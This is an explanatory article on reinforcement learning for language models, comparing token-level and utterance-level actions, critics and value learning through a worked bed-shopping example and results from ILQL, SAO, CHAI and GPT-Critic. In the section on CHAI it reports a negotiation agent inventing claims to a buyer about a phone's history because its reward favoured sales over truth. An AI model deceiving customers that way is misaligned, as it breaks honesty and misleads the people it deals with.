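# Token-Level and Utterance-Level Actions in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

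## The decisions a language model makes in a conversation

Reinforcement learning methods train a system to make a series of decisions, using a numerical reward that measures how good the results are. Developers apply them to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents, after those models have learned to predict text. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In a conversation, it also writes several replies, and a user or computer system responds between them. Either a single token or a whole reply, which researchers call an utterance, can therefore count as a decision. Training methods exist for both. They differ in what they estimate and in how they link a reward that arrives late in a conversation to the words that led to it.

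### A request for a bed

Suppose a user tells a language model that works as a shopping assistant that they need a bed. Half the time, the model replies with a list of beds. Otherwise it first asks "Which size?" or "Which colour?", with equal probability. Listing beds immediately leads to a suitable purchase in 40 per cent of cases, asking about size in 90 per cent and asking about colour in 70 per cent. These figures are made up, but they are enough to illustrate every basic term with a number, and later sections reuse them.

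*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains the standard vocabulary in detail. The model is the agent, and whatever responds to it, here the user and the shop, is the environment. The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, which for a language model is normally all the text so far. An *action* is what the agent chooses, and the *policy* is its rule for choosing, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. After each action, the environment supplies a new state and a *reward*. In the bed conversation, the reward is 1 at a suitable purchase and 0 at all other times.

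The *return* is the sum of rewards from some point to the end of the conversation:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies future reward once per decision step, so a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1. Generated text ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. With γ at 1, the return of a bed conversation is either 1 or 0.

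Two conversations that start from the same request can end differently, because the model samples its words and users vary. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return to expect on average when the model follows its policy from there. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the model takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If an action is a whole reply, the three success rates above are the Q values of the three replies, and the value of the state in which the user has just asked for a bed is their average, weighted by how often the model gives each one:

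V = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.6

The *advantage* of an action a in state s is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) defines it as a measure of whether the action is better or worse than the policy's average action in that state.

| Reply | How often | Action value Q | Advantage Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists beds at once | 0.50 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
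| "Which size?" | 0.25 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| "Which colour?" | 0.25 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

The advantages in a state always sum to zero when each is weighted by how often the model takes that action. They also depend on the policy. If the model started asking "Which size?" every time and handled the rest of the conversation as before, V would rise to 0.9. The advantage of asking about colour would then be −0.2, even though asking about it would lead to a bed sale as often as it does now.

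### From advantages to training

A policy-gradient method changes the weights of the model so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. Writing J for the expected return and π for the policy, the direction of the change is

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of weight change that most increases the probability of the action the model took. The advantage sets the size of the step in that direction, and reverses it when negative. In the bed example, the update makes the immediate list less likely and the questions more likely, with the strongest push towards "Which size?".

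The training program has no access to these advantages, only to a batch of conversations that each ended in 1 or 0. The oldest remedy, an algorithm named REINFORCE, replaces the advantage in the formula with the observed return. This is right on average but very noisy. An immediate list gets full credit if the conversation happens to end in the sale of a bed, and a question about size gets none if the conversation happens to fail. Subtracting an estimate of V from the return removes some of the noise without changing the average update, because V is the same whichever action the model took. A poor estimate may make the updates noisier, but even then the average stays the same, as *Le Critique* (2026), a paper on value functions for language models, points out.

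The network that estimates values for this purpose is the *critic*, and the model that generates the text is the *actor*. The best-known actor-critic method for language models is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips each update to limit its size. A critic is optional, and it takes a lot of memory because it is typically another full-sized language model. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic have become the default. For instance, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average.

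Where there is a critic, it has to learn from something. Say the model has asked "Which size?" and the user has answered "Double". A Monte Carlo method waits for the end of the conversation and trains the critic's estimate towards the observed return, 1 or 0. A *bootstrapping* method, also called temporal-difference learning, trains it towards the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate for the next state:

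target = r + γV(s′)

In this case r is 0, so the target is whatever the critic currently predicts for a conversation that contains the answer "Double". Learning can start before anyone knows whether the user bought a bed, and the target does not vary between 1 and 0, but an error in the later estimate spreads to the earlier one. Both methods are ways of doing *credit assignment*, or working out which decisions caused a later reward. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, nearly all work on language models uses Monte Carlo returns, and bootstrapping remains largely unexplored.

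Methods also differ in whose conversations they learn from. *On-policy* methods use only text that the current policy produced, and discard it after a few updates. *Off-policy* methods also use text from earlier versions of the model or from other models. Old data can be misleading because, for example, if an earlier version asked about size and then handled the follow-up badly, its failures make the question seem less useful than it is for the current model. One common correction reweights old actions by the ratio of their probabilities under the new and the old policy, but these ratios can vary greatly.

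Language models are trained almost entirely on-policy because, according to Yang and colleagues, a new sample requires only running the model, which is cheap compared with operating robots or laboratory equipment. This reasoning holds for mathematics problems with checkable answers, but much less for conversations with people. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) argue in *ArCHer* that interaction with people or web servers is slow and expensive enough to make on-policy methods impractical, since these methods cannot reuse past conversations.

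### Tokens as actions and utterances as actions

The bed example treated a whole reply as one action, but most training software for language models uses a smaller unit. With either unit, the same conversation can be modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward and a discount factor.

In the token-level process, the state is the conversation up to and including the last token written, and the action is the next token. Within a reply, the next state is the old one with that token appended, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write as concatenation in *From r to Q*. This rule is deterministic, so while the model is writing, all the randomness comes from its own sampling. Once the reply ends and somebody answers, their answer adds randomness from outside the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues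 (2025) observe in *Turn-PPO* that the state grows by one token at a time within a reply and by an entire block of outside text between replies.

In the utterance-level process, the state is the conversation through the user's latest message. The action is the model's whole reply, and the next state adds that reply and any response to it. Every step here has an uncertain result. After the model asks "Which size?", the user may write "Double", ask "What sizes are there?", or close the window. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) adopts this formulation because feedback from the environment is random at each turn.

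Zhou and colleagues illustrate the two processes with a web agent shopping for a bed. The command "search[queen-sized bed, black]" is one action in the utterance-level process, while "search", "[" and "queen" are separate actions in the token-level process. Other papers use different names for the utterance level. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains models on two-player games, calls it turn-level, and Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, call it sequence-level. Some methods use action units between the two levels. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes methods that treat a chunk of tokens making up a reasoning step as one action.

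A language model generates text in the same way whether its actions are defined as tokens or as utterances. The choice affects how training accounts for the text. The probability of an utterance is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If the model starts its reply with "Which" half the time and follows it with "size" in half of those cases, it asks "Which size?" in a quarter of conversations, as in the table (ignoring the question mark).

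Treating each token as an action, rather than each utterance, gives the model many more decisions but far fewer options for each one. Murphy trains a small model to guess a secret number between 1 and 10, with a program that answers "higher" or "lower". The model needs about three turns, and at the start of training it writes about 900 tokens in each, mostly reasoning. That makes about three decisions at the utterance level and 2,700 at the token level. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which has 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3. The number of possible ten-token replies from that vocabulary is around 10⁵¹, which is too many to list.

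### The horizon over which value counts

The *horizon* is how far into the future the value function counts reward. Whether the actions are tokens or whole utterances, the horizon can extend to the end of the current reply or to the end of the conversation.

The two choices are easy to confuse because the most familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fixes both at once. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) notes that RLHF systems typically deal with a single turn and so do reinforcement learning only at the token level. The reward model scores the reply as a whole, and the usual PPO implementation assigns this score to the token that ends the reply,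 in addition to a small penalty at every token for diverging from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues find an "interesting contradiction" in that the reward treats the reply as one decision, while the value function and the optimisation work token by token. The horizon ends with the reply, so a token's value in ordinary RLHF is a forecast of the current reply's score and does not take the user's next message into account.

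| Action unit | Value counts to the end of the reply | Value counts to the end of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Ordinary single-turn RLHF: many small decisions, one score when the reply ends | Every token's value predicts the final outcome, across all later replies and answers |
| Utterance | One decision and one score, with no later state to consider | One decision per turn, each followed by an answer the model cannot foresee |

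Li and colleagues give the PPO objective for the same four combinations. The lower left cell is a *contextual bandit*, which Hu and colleagues describe as the utterance-level process reduced to a single turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the upper right cell. It assigns one reward for the whole interaction to the last token the model writes, and zero to every earlier token. ArCHer, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines both rows of the right-hand column, with an utterance-level critic and an actor that learns token by token.

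For the bed request, the horizon matters more than whether an action is a token or an utterance. No purchase happens inside the first reply, so a value function that counted purchases but stopped at the end of that reply would give all three replies a value of zero. A developer who trains on single replies therefore needs a substitute, usually a score for how good the reply looks, and a list of beds may well look more helpful than a two-word question. Zhou and colleagues argue that single-turn training pushes a model to settle the request at once, with as much information as it can fit in, while a model trained over several turns can learn to gather information first. Switching from tokens to utterances would not help, because training would still maximize the same score. A judge that considered later turns could score the question higher, but training would then be only as good as the judge's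 guess about how the conversation would continue.

Extending the horizon beyond a single reply adds difficulties. Murphy notes that the effect of an action on the environment is typically unknown and may be random, that the reward may come late, and that some actions cannot be undone. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), which contrasts one-step training on preferences with multi-step training of agents, adds that an agent sees only part of the true state. The shopping assistant, for example, cannot see the size the user has in mind because it is not in the text, which is why "Which size?" is worth 0.9 and an immediate list only 0.4. An utterance-level critic has to learn those two values. A token-level critic whose horizon extends to the end of the conversation must also learn a value for the moment when the model has written only "Which".

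## Learning a value for every token

Under the model's current policy, the value after "Which" is 0.8, the average of 0.9 for asking about size and 0.7 for asking about colour. Suppose every immediate list of beds begins with "Here". A token-level critic then has to learn an action value of 0.4 for "Here" and 0.8 for "Which". The state before the reply is worth 0.6, so "Which" has an advantage of +0.2. After "Which", "size" has an advantage of +0.1 and "colour" has an advantage of −0.1. The advantages along "Which size?" sum to +0.3, the same as when the whole reply was one action, but training can now credit the decision to ask something separately from the choice of what to ask.

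### How ILQL trains its critic

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), a method from 2022, learns such values through offline reinforcement learning, which means it trains only on stored conversations. It starts from a language model that imitates those conversations, then trains two estimates, Q for every possible next token and V for the state.

ILQL trains Q at every token toward the bootstrapped target r + γV(s′). After the last token of a reply, s′ includes the user's answer. Because ILQL fits Q with an ordinary squared error, Q approaches the average of this target over the answers that users gave.

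V is harder to learn. Averaging Q over the tokens in the data would give the value of the policy that produced the data, but the aim is to find a better policy. Standard Q-learning sets V to the highest Q among all possible actions. This often goes wrong with a fixed dataset, because the highest estimate may belong to a token that nobody wrote in that situation, so no data corrected it. Zhou and colleagues warn that optimizing Q directly on such data often leads to severe overestimation and divergence.

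ILQL instead trains V with an *expectile loss*, which penalizes errors in the two directions unequally:

L(V) = |τ − 1(Q < V)| × (Q − V)²

The term 1(Q < V) equals 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, which pushes V towards the Q of the better tokens in the data. At τ = 0.5, V is the plain average, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among tokens in the data. In the state after "Which", V is 0.7 + 0.2τ, which gives 0.8 for τ = 0.5 and 0.88 for τ = 0.9. With 0.88 as the target for "Which", V before the reply rises from 0.6 to about 0.83. ILQL also adds a penalty that lowers Q for tokens absent from the data.

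Separating Q from V prevents lucky outcomes from inflating the value. Four in ten immediate lists end in a sale, and an expectile over individual outcomes would give those conversations extra weight. Q has already averaged over what users did next, so the list's value stays at 0.4 and the expectile favours only better choices of token.

When the model writes, ILQL leaves the imitation model's weights alone and shifts its token probabilities:

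π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here π₀ is the imitation model and β sets how much weight the critic gets. V is the same for every token in a state, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With τ = 0.9 and β = 4, the bed example gives the following results.

| Reply | Imitation model | With ILQL's values |
|---|---|---|
| Lists beds at once | 50% | 13% |
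| "Which size?" | 25% | 60% |
| "Which colour?" | 25% | 27% |

The critic has to run alongside the model for every token the model writes. PPO avoids this extra computation because its training updates the model's own weights.

### Small action sets and long chains

ILQL can do all this because its action set is only the vocabulary. One pass of the critic produces a Q value for every token, and the largest is then easy to find. This would be impossible if the actions were whole replies, because there are too many possible replies to score each one.

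Bootstrapping also allows what *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) calls trajectory stitching, which means combining good actions from different conversations, none of which was good throughout. If one conversation has a useful question followed by a bad recommendation, and others show good recommendations in similar situations, the question can still get a high value. Its Monte Carlo target would reflect only the first conversation's failure. In text, though, the state is the whole history, so two conversations that have diverged never reach exactly the same state again. Stitching therefore depends on the critic giving similar values to different histories where the same next move is appropriate.

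The drawback of learning a value for every token is the number of steps between a decision and its reward. Suppose the model writes 20 replies of 15 tokens in a dialogue, with one reward at the end. Training typically updates all 300 positions together, using targets from an earlier copy of the critic. In the first round, only the last token's target includes the reward. In the second round, the target for the token before it also reflects the reward, and each later round extends this back by one more token. The reward therefore takes 300 rounds to reach the first token, or 20 rounds to reach the first reply if each reply is one action.

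Training time can't be read directly from this count, because updating a neural network at one position also changes its estimates at similar positions, so some of the signal arrives sooner. But errors also pass along the chain, and a longer chain has more steps where they can arise. A discount factor below 1 also shrinks the reward 300 times instead of 20 unless the developer adjusts it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the very slow learning of token-level methods to these long horizons, and longer replies make the imbalance worse.

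All of this applies to one-step backups. With Monte Carlo targets, the first token gets a signal in the first round however many tokens follow it, but the signal is noisier.

### Early results with small models

Abdulhai and colleagues' LMRL-Gym benchmark allows a fairly direct comparison between the two. Three of its eight tasks are dialogues: Twenty Questions, a game of guessing somebody's home city, and a negotiation between a car dealer and a buyer. The other five are text versions of games such as mazes, Wordle and chess. In the dialogues, language models play the other side. For the two guessing games, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 conversations, trained a pair of GPT-2 models on them, and had those models talk to each other until there were 100,000 conversations.

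Every method used GPT-2 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The Monte Carlo method and ILQL both learn values at every token and use them to shift the probabilities of an imitation model. They differ mainly in that the Monte Carlo method trains its values to match the observed return, while ILQL trains them to match a bootstrapped estimate. Filtered imitation copies the most successful conversations. PPO could also collect new conversations, up to 100,000 samples. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the highest possible return.

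| Task | Replies per conversation | Filtered imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 19.7 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 19.7 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Wordle | 4.8 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess endgames | 11.9 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 14.9 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 18.8 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
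| Car Dealer | 16.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL did best in the mazes, where the researchers had arranged the data so that only attempts starting near the goal reached it. A model that starts far away has to piece together a route, and bootstrapping should help with that. In all three dialogue tasks the simpler Monte Carlo method did better, and on Car Dealer ILQL scored below the average of the conversations it had learned from. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may be harder to scale to complex text.

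The backup count fits most of this pattern. A maze takes about as many turns as a city-guessing game, but "move up" is far shorter than a question about somebody's home town, so the chain of tokens is shorter. Chess endgames don't fit, because the moves are short and ILQL still did worse than Monte Carlo. Since every method in the table works at the token level, the benchmark gives little evidence of how an utterance-level critic would have done.

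Zhou and colleagues, who developed ArCHer, had worse results with two token-level methods. On one of their tasks, token-level ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while filtered imitation took less than one. That difference matters when choosing a method, but filtered imitation trains no critic, so the action unit alone cannot explain it. They also built a token-level deep Q-network (DQN), which uses the plain maximum in its target where ILQL uses an expectile. It never achieved non-zero performance on their tasks, and they left it out of their results. They found no earlier evaluation of such a method to compare it with, so this is a single team's result, and the failure could be due to their implementation as much as to the idea.

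These are early results on small models. Most of the ArCHer experiments used a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters. In LMRL-Gym, GPT-4 scored 95.7 and 92.3 on the two guessing games with only examples in its prompt, beating every trained model, perhaps because a related model had written the original data. The simulated speakers are another weakness. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that the simulated answers may differ drastically from those of real people.

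### Token-level values over hundreds of turns

Newer work keeps the token-level critic and gives up one-step backups. It relies on generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO commonly uses to turn a critic's values into advantages. GAE starts from the critic's error at each step, the difference between the bootstrapped target and the current estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then adds up the errors from that step onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step:

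Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, only the next estimate counts, as in a one-step backup. If λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate values cancel out and leave the full return minus V(sₜ), as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains. A final reward then reaches all 300 tokens in a single calculation. When λ is between 0 and 1, an error's weight shrinks with each step it is carried back. With λ at 0.95 and γ at 1, the last error in the 300-token dialogue reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.0000002. Over 20 steps, the weight would be 0.38.

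*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies GAE to agents that work for up to 300 turns with 128,000 tokens of context. Its method, SAO, uses one attempt per prompt and trains on each attempt as soon as it ends, whereas GRPO waits for a group of attempts. SAO trains the critic with λ at 1, so the critic's target is the observed return. For the actor, it sets λ to 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the length of the text in tokens, so an error at the end reaches the first token with a weight of about one half, however long the text is.

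SAO also skips *observation tokens*, the text that comes from a user or a tool. In the bed conversation, GAE would go straight from the question mark in "Which size?" to the first token of the model's next reply, with no step for the user's "Double":

δ = r + γV(first token of next reply) − V(last token of this reply)

Skipping the observation tokens removes the need to estimate values in the middle of somebody else's text, and avoids the extra decay those tokens would cause. Hou and colleagues argue that it filters out the randomness of the environment. That seems too strong, because the model starts its next reply after reading the observation, so the value there still depends on what the user or tool wrote. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, link replies in the same way and set both γ and λ to 1 for the token-level part of their critic.

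An agent's attempt at a task may be too long for its context window. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model, trained with SAO, that writes a summary when space runs short and continues from there. This splits one attempt into several segments that share a single final reward. The training program computes advantages within each segment and then multiplies them by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments. Each token's credit therefore reflects its full distance from the reward, even if the earlier text is no longer in the model's context.

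The models in these experiments are much larger than GPT-2. Hou and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, raising its success rate on the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Verified from 23.0 to 29.8 per cent. GRPO with the same clipping reached 27.0 per cent. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, also used SAO in its training. So token-level values can work over very long horizons, at least for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Hou and colleagues caution that their findings may not transfer to smaller models or to ordinary RLHF.

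The results depend heavily on the critic. When they replaced it with a running average of recent rewards for each prompt, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems fell from 97.3 to 79.8 per cent. To get a good critic, they trained it on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning began, updated it twice for every update of the actor, and froze its attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable. *Li²SAO* (2026) skips the critic's initial training and treats the resulting errors in GAE as its central problem.

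Hou and colleagues also tried giving each turn a single value and advantage. After 400 training steps, the token-level version scored 89.8 per cent on AIME 2025, against 87.3 and 85.8 for two turn-level versions. They attribute the gain to the finer training signal. However, both turn-level versions took the value of a turn from predictions inside the model's reply, so the baseline already included part of the reply's contribution. A fairer comparison would have used a critic that values the state before the reply. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) found the reverse in its own setting, where switching from reply-level to token-level advantages lowered average success from 54.4 to 50.1 per cent.

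SAO loses ILQL's ability to learn from old conversations because it ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. In the mathematics experiments, it ignored tokens whose ratio of new to old probability was below 0.7 or above 6. This range allows a short delay between writing and training, but a shop's archive of past chats, written by staff or by other models, would be largely unusable. An offline token-level method can still learn from the archive. It can use final returns, in which case a question's value depends on how well the original writer followed it up, or it can use backups that pass through every token.

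## Learning a value for every utterance

An utterance-level critic takes the conversation and one complete reply as input and outputs the expected return if the model sends that reply. It needs a separate pass for each reply it scores, whereas a token-level critic can score every possible next token in a single pass.

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses such a critic for negotiations over second-hand goods. The critic averages a GPT-2 model's internal representations to get one vector for the conversation and one for the reply. A small two-layer network then computes a score from these vectors, the price and the type of message.

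The bootstrapped target is still r + γV(s′), but s′ is now always the conversation after the other side has answered. Tokens inside a reply are no longer separate steps, so a dialogue with 20 replies has 20 steps however long the replies are. But the critic doesn't assign separate credit to individual tokens such as "Which" or "size".

It is therefore fairly simple to learn how good the current replies are, since each target needs only the next stretch of conversation, but it is much harder to find better ones.

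### Why the best reply is out of reach

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Zhou and colleagues mention replies of up to 64 tokens in their tasks, which gives

50,257⁶⁴ ≈ 10³⁰¹

possible replies of the full length. A computer that had scored a billion replies a second since the beginning of the universe would have got through fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

Standard Q-learning would need this search both in training, where the target contains the value of the best next reply, and whenever the model replies. Faster computers wouldn't fully solve the problem. Most of these strings are nonsense unlike anything in the training data, so Q-learning would overestimate values even more than it does over tokens. A practical method has to shorten the search and restrict it to plausible replies.

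### Ranking a few candidates

CHAI does both by sampling. A GPT-2 model that imitates human sellers proposes a few replies, and the critic compares only those. The training target becomes

target = r + γ max[Q(s′, a₁), …, Q(s′, aₙ)]

where a₁ to aₙ are replies that the language model proposes in the next state. Verma and colleagues generated five for each recorded turn in advance and reused them throughout training. The language model itself stays frozen while the critic learns.

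CHAI's data came from CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 Craigslist advertisements with negotiations between crowd workers playing buyer and seller. CHAI plays the seller. Its reward at the end is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection. At each turn, the language model writes five replies with blanks for prices, and CHAI draws five prices between 70 and 100 per cent of the last offer. The critic then gives each of the 25 combinations a score, Q. Always sending the highest-scoring reply made the conversations repetitive, so CHAI picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(Q), which strongly favours high scores.

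The researchers tested three versions. The second adds a penalty that lowers the scores of replies that don't appear in the data, and the third learns which prices to propose. Each seller negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers. In the results below, a rejected deal counts as zero revenue. The last row shows the strongest earlier system, which picks a type of move, such as a counter-offer, and retrieves a sentence to fit it.

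| Seller | Deals accepted | Revenue as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 imitation model alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| CHAI, basic | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI with penalty | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI with learned prices | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Retrieval-based seller | 80.4% | 0.66 |

CHAI did far better than the imitation model, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the critic, because the separate price sampler may also have helped and no baseline picked at random from the same 25 candidates. Compared with the retrieval-based seller, whose moves researchers had to define by hand, the version of CHAI with the penalty closed significantly more deals but did not earn significantly more.

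In a small study, 16 people each negotiated twice with three of the sellers. They rated basic CHAI at 3.91 out of 5 for coherence and the imitation model at 2.66. Their fluency ratings were much closer, at 4.31 and 4.06, as expected when the same kind of model writes both sellers' sentences.

A critic trained this way gives higher values to utterances that tend to lead to a sale. In one sample conversation, CHAI told a buyer that it had bought a phone new from an Apple store and used it for a month, but neither claim was in the advertisement. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not encourage truthfulness.

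### What ranking cannot find

Re-ranking can never beat the best of the k candidates, and these all come from the frozen model. Suppose the shopping assistant has a fourth reply, "Which size and colour?", which always leads to a suitable purchase. The model writes it once in every 100 conversations, in place of an immediate list of beds. With k = 5, the chance that it appears among the candidates is

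1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.049

So even a perfect critic could choose it in only about 5 per cent of conversations. In general, ranking k samples can multiply a reply's probability by at most k.

Ranking still helps in this example. If a perfect critic ranks five candidates for this one reply, the sales rate rises from 61 to 85 per cent. But nearly all of this gain comes from choosing "Which size?" more often. Without the fourth reply, the rate would still be 84 per cent. A model that always asked about both size and colour would reach 100 per cent.

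Increasing k helps only slowly, since an even chance of seeing the rare reply takes 69 candidates and a 95 per cent chance takes 299. The system has to write and score every candidate at each turn, even after training, when real users are waiting. Zhou and colleagues, who used CHAI as a baseline, stopped at k = 5 because CHAI already took about four times as long to run as their own method. They suspect that the frozen model limited CHAI's final performance.

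The critic's mistakes also matter more as k grows. If each score contains some random error, the winner among 300 candidates is more likely to have won because of a lucky error than the winner among five. One way to reduce this problem is to score unfamiliar replies pessimistically. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) runs the critic several times on the same reply with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and uses the lowest result as the score. This penalizes replies more when their results vary widely between runs. It can protect against bad choices, but it may also reject a good reply simply because it is unusual.

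### Looking in the right category

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) found that dialogue policies performed better when they sampled more replies. The researchers attribute the weakness of random sampling to the scarcity of high-value replies. They train a Q-function at two levels of detail instead of just drawing more samples. The coarse level identifies the most promising category of reply, which then guides the sampling of individual replies.

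To see why this could help, suppose that 5 per cent of the shopping assistant's replies ask about two features at once, and that a fifth of those are "Which size and colour?". That reply still has an overall probability of 0.01. Five draws from all replies include it 5 per cent of the time, but five draws from the two-feature replies include it 67 per cent of the time.

The gain depends on the categories. If the coarse value is something like an average, the method will miss an excellent reply in a mostly poor category. Someone also has to choose categories that separate good replies from bad ones, which is easier when they already know what a good reply looks like. Cho and colleagues report that their method beat their baselines in automatic measures and human evaluations and needed fewer rounds of policy improvement. Their rewards were meant to capture emotional nuances in conversation,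 so the experiments give little indication of how well the method would work for a task like selling beds.

### Choosing from a list of valid actions

Some environments accept only a few commands, which removes the need to sample. An agent in a simulated house might have the options "Walk to TV", "Walk to coffee table" and "Walk to kitchen". The methods GLAM and TWOSOME use a language model to choose from such a list and train the model with reinforcement learning on the whole command. *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes how both methods work.

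The language model never writes a command freely. The program calculates the probability of each complete command by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1 over the list. Multiplication favours short commands, because every further token can only lower the product. TWOSOME corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the length L of the command:

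π(a | s) = exp(log π₀(a | s) / L(a)) / Σ exp(log π₀(a′ | s) / L(a′))

Here π₀ is the language model's own probability for the full string, and the sum runs over every command a′ on the list. If the list has only two commands, one with two tokens of probability 0.5 each and the other with six tokens of probability 0.7 each, their products are 0.25 and about 0.12. Without the correction, the agent would choose the short command 68 per cent of the time. The correction replaces each product with the typical probability per token, 0.5 or 0.7, so the agent chooses the short command 42 per cent of the time.

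With a list this short, a critic can score every option and always find the one it rates highest. A useful command on the list gets scored even if the model rarely writes it. But training can't produce an action that isn't on the list. If the shop's list contained only the three original replies, the assistant could never learn to ask about size and colour together.

Wen and colleagues point out that GLAM and TWOSOME rely on people to restrict the actions and cannot handle environments where this is impossible. They give data-science programming as an example, since nobody can list every program the agent might need to write. Open conversation has the same problem. A shop could write a few hundred standard replies, but the assistant would then struggle with the first customer who asked whether a bed would fit up a spiral staircase. (Other methods keep a short list but fill it with goals or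 strategies, leaving the wording to the language model.)

### Imitating the critic's choices

If the model learns from the replies that the critic prefers, the next set of candidates can be better than the last. Jang, Lee and Kim (2022) did this in *GPT-Critic*, which trains a GPT-2 model on recorded dialogues. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the critic on the dataset. Its target uses the next reply in the data, so training does not depend on scores for unfamiliar replies.
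2. Sample five candidate replies from the current model at each point in the recorded dialogues.
3. Replace the recorded reply with the candidate that the critic ranks highest.
4. Fine-tune the language model to imitate the revised dialogues, then start again.

Each round of ranking can now build on the results of the previous one. With a critic that is always right and a model that copies its choices exactly, the probability of "Which size and colour?" would rise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent after one round, 22 per cent after two and 72 per cent after three. The trained model also needs to write only one reply when somebody uses it. Because it imitates sentences that a language model wrote, it is unlikely to drift into gibberish, a common failure when training on dialogue with standard reinforcement learning methods.

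A reply still has to appear before the model can imitate it. A reply with a probability of one in a million would have only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in 50,000 samples. Training on similar replies might make it more likely, but this is not guaranteed. Errors compound too. If the critic overrates a bad reply, each round makes that reply more common, and an offline method collects no new conversations that could expose the mistake.

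Revising old dialogues creates another problem because the user's next message stays the same. If "Which size?" replaces a list of beds, the customer may still answer "I like the second one". The critic in the next round then learns from a conversation that no longer makes sense.

The main test was MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services, with 8,438 for training and 1,000 for testing. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with those of other systems. UBAR is the GPT-2 system that GPT-Critic builds on. "Suitable option" is the share of dialogues where the system offered an appropriate place or service, and "all requests" is the share where it gave all the information the user wanted. The combined score adds the average of these two shares to a measure of how closely the wording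 matches the original replies.

| System | Suitable option | All requests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 87.5% | 74.4% | 98.6 |
| GPT-Critic | 90.1% | 76.6% | 101.1 |
| Best system of Feng and colleagues | 92.6% | 84.3% | 106.8 |

GPT-Critic improved on UBAR by two or three percentage points on both measures. Feng and colleagues did better than GPT-Critic without learning any value across turns. They trained a reward model to score individual turns so that the summed scores would rank whole dialogues correctly, and set the discount factor to 0, which makes each reply's value equal to its immediate reward. They had found that also learning an action value could make training less stable. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they started from a different language model and trained their reward model on the same combined score that appears in the table.

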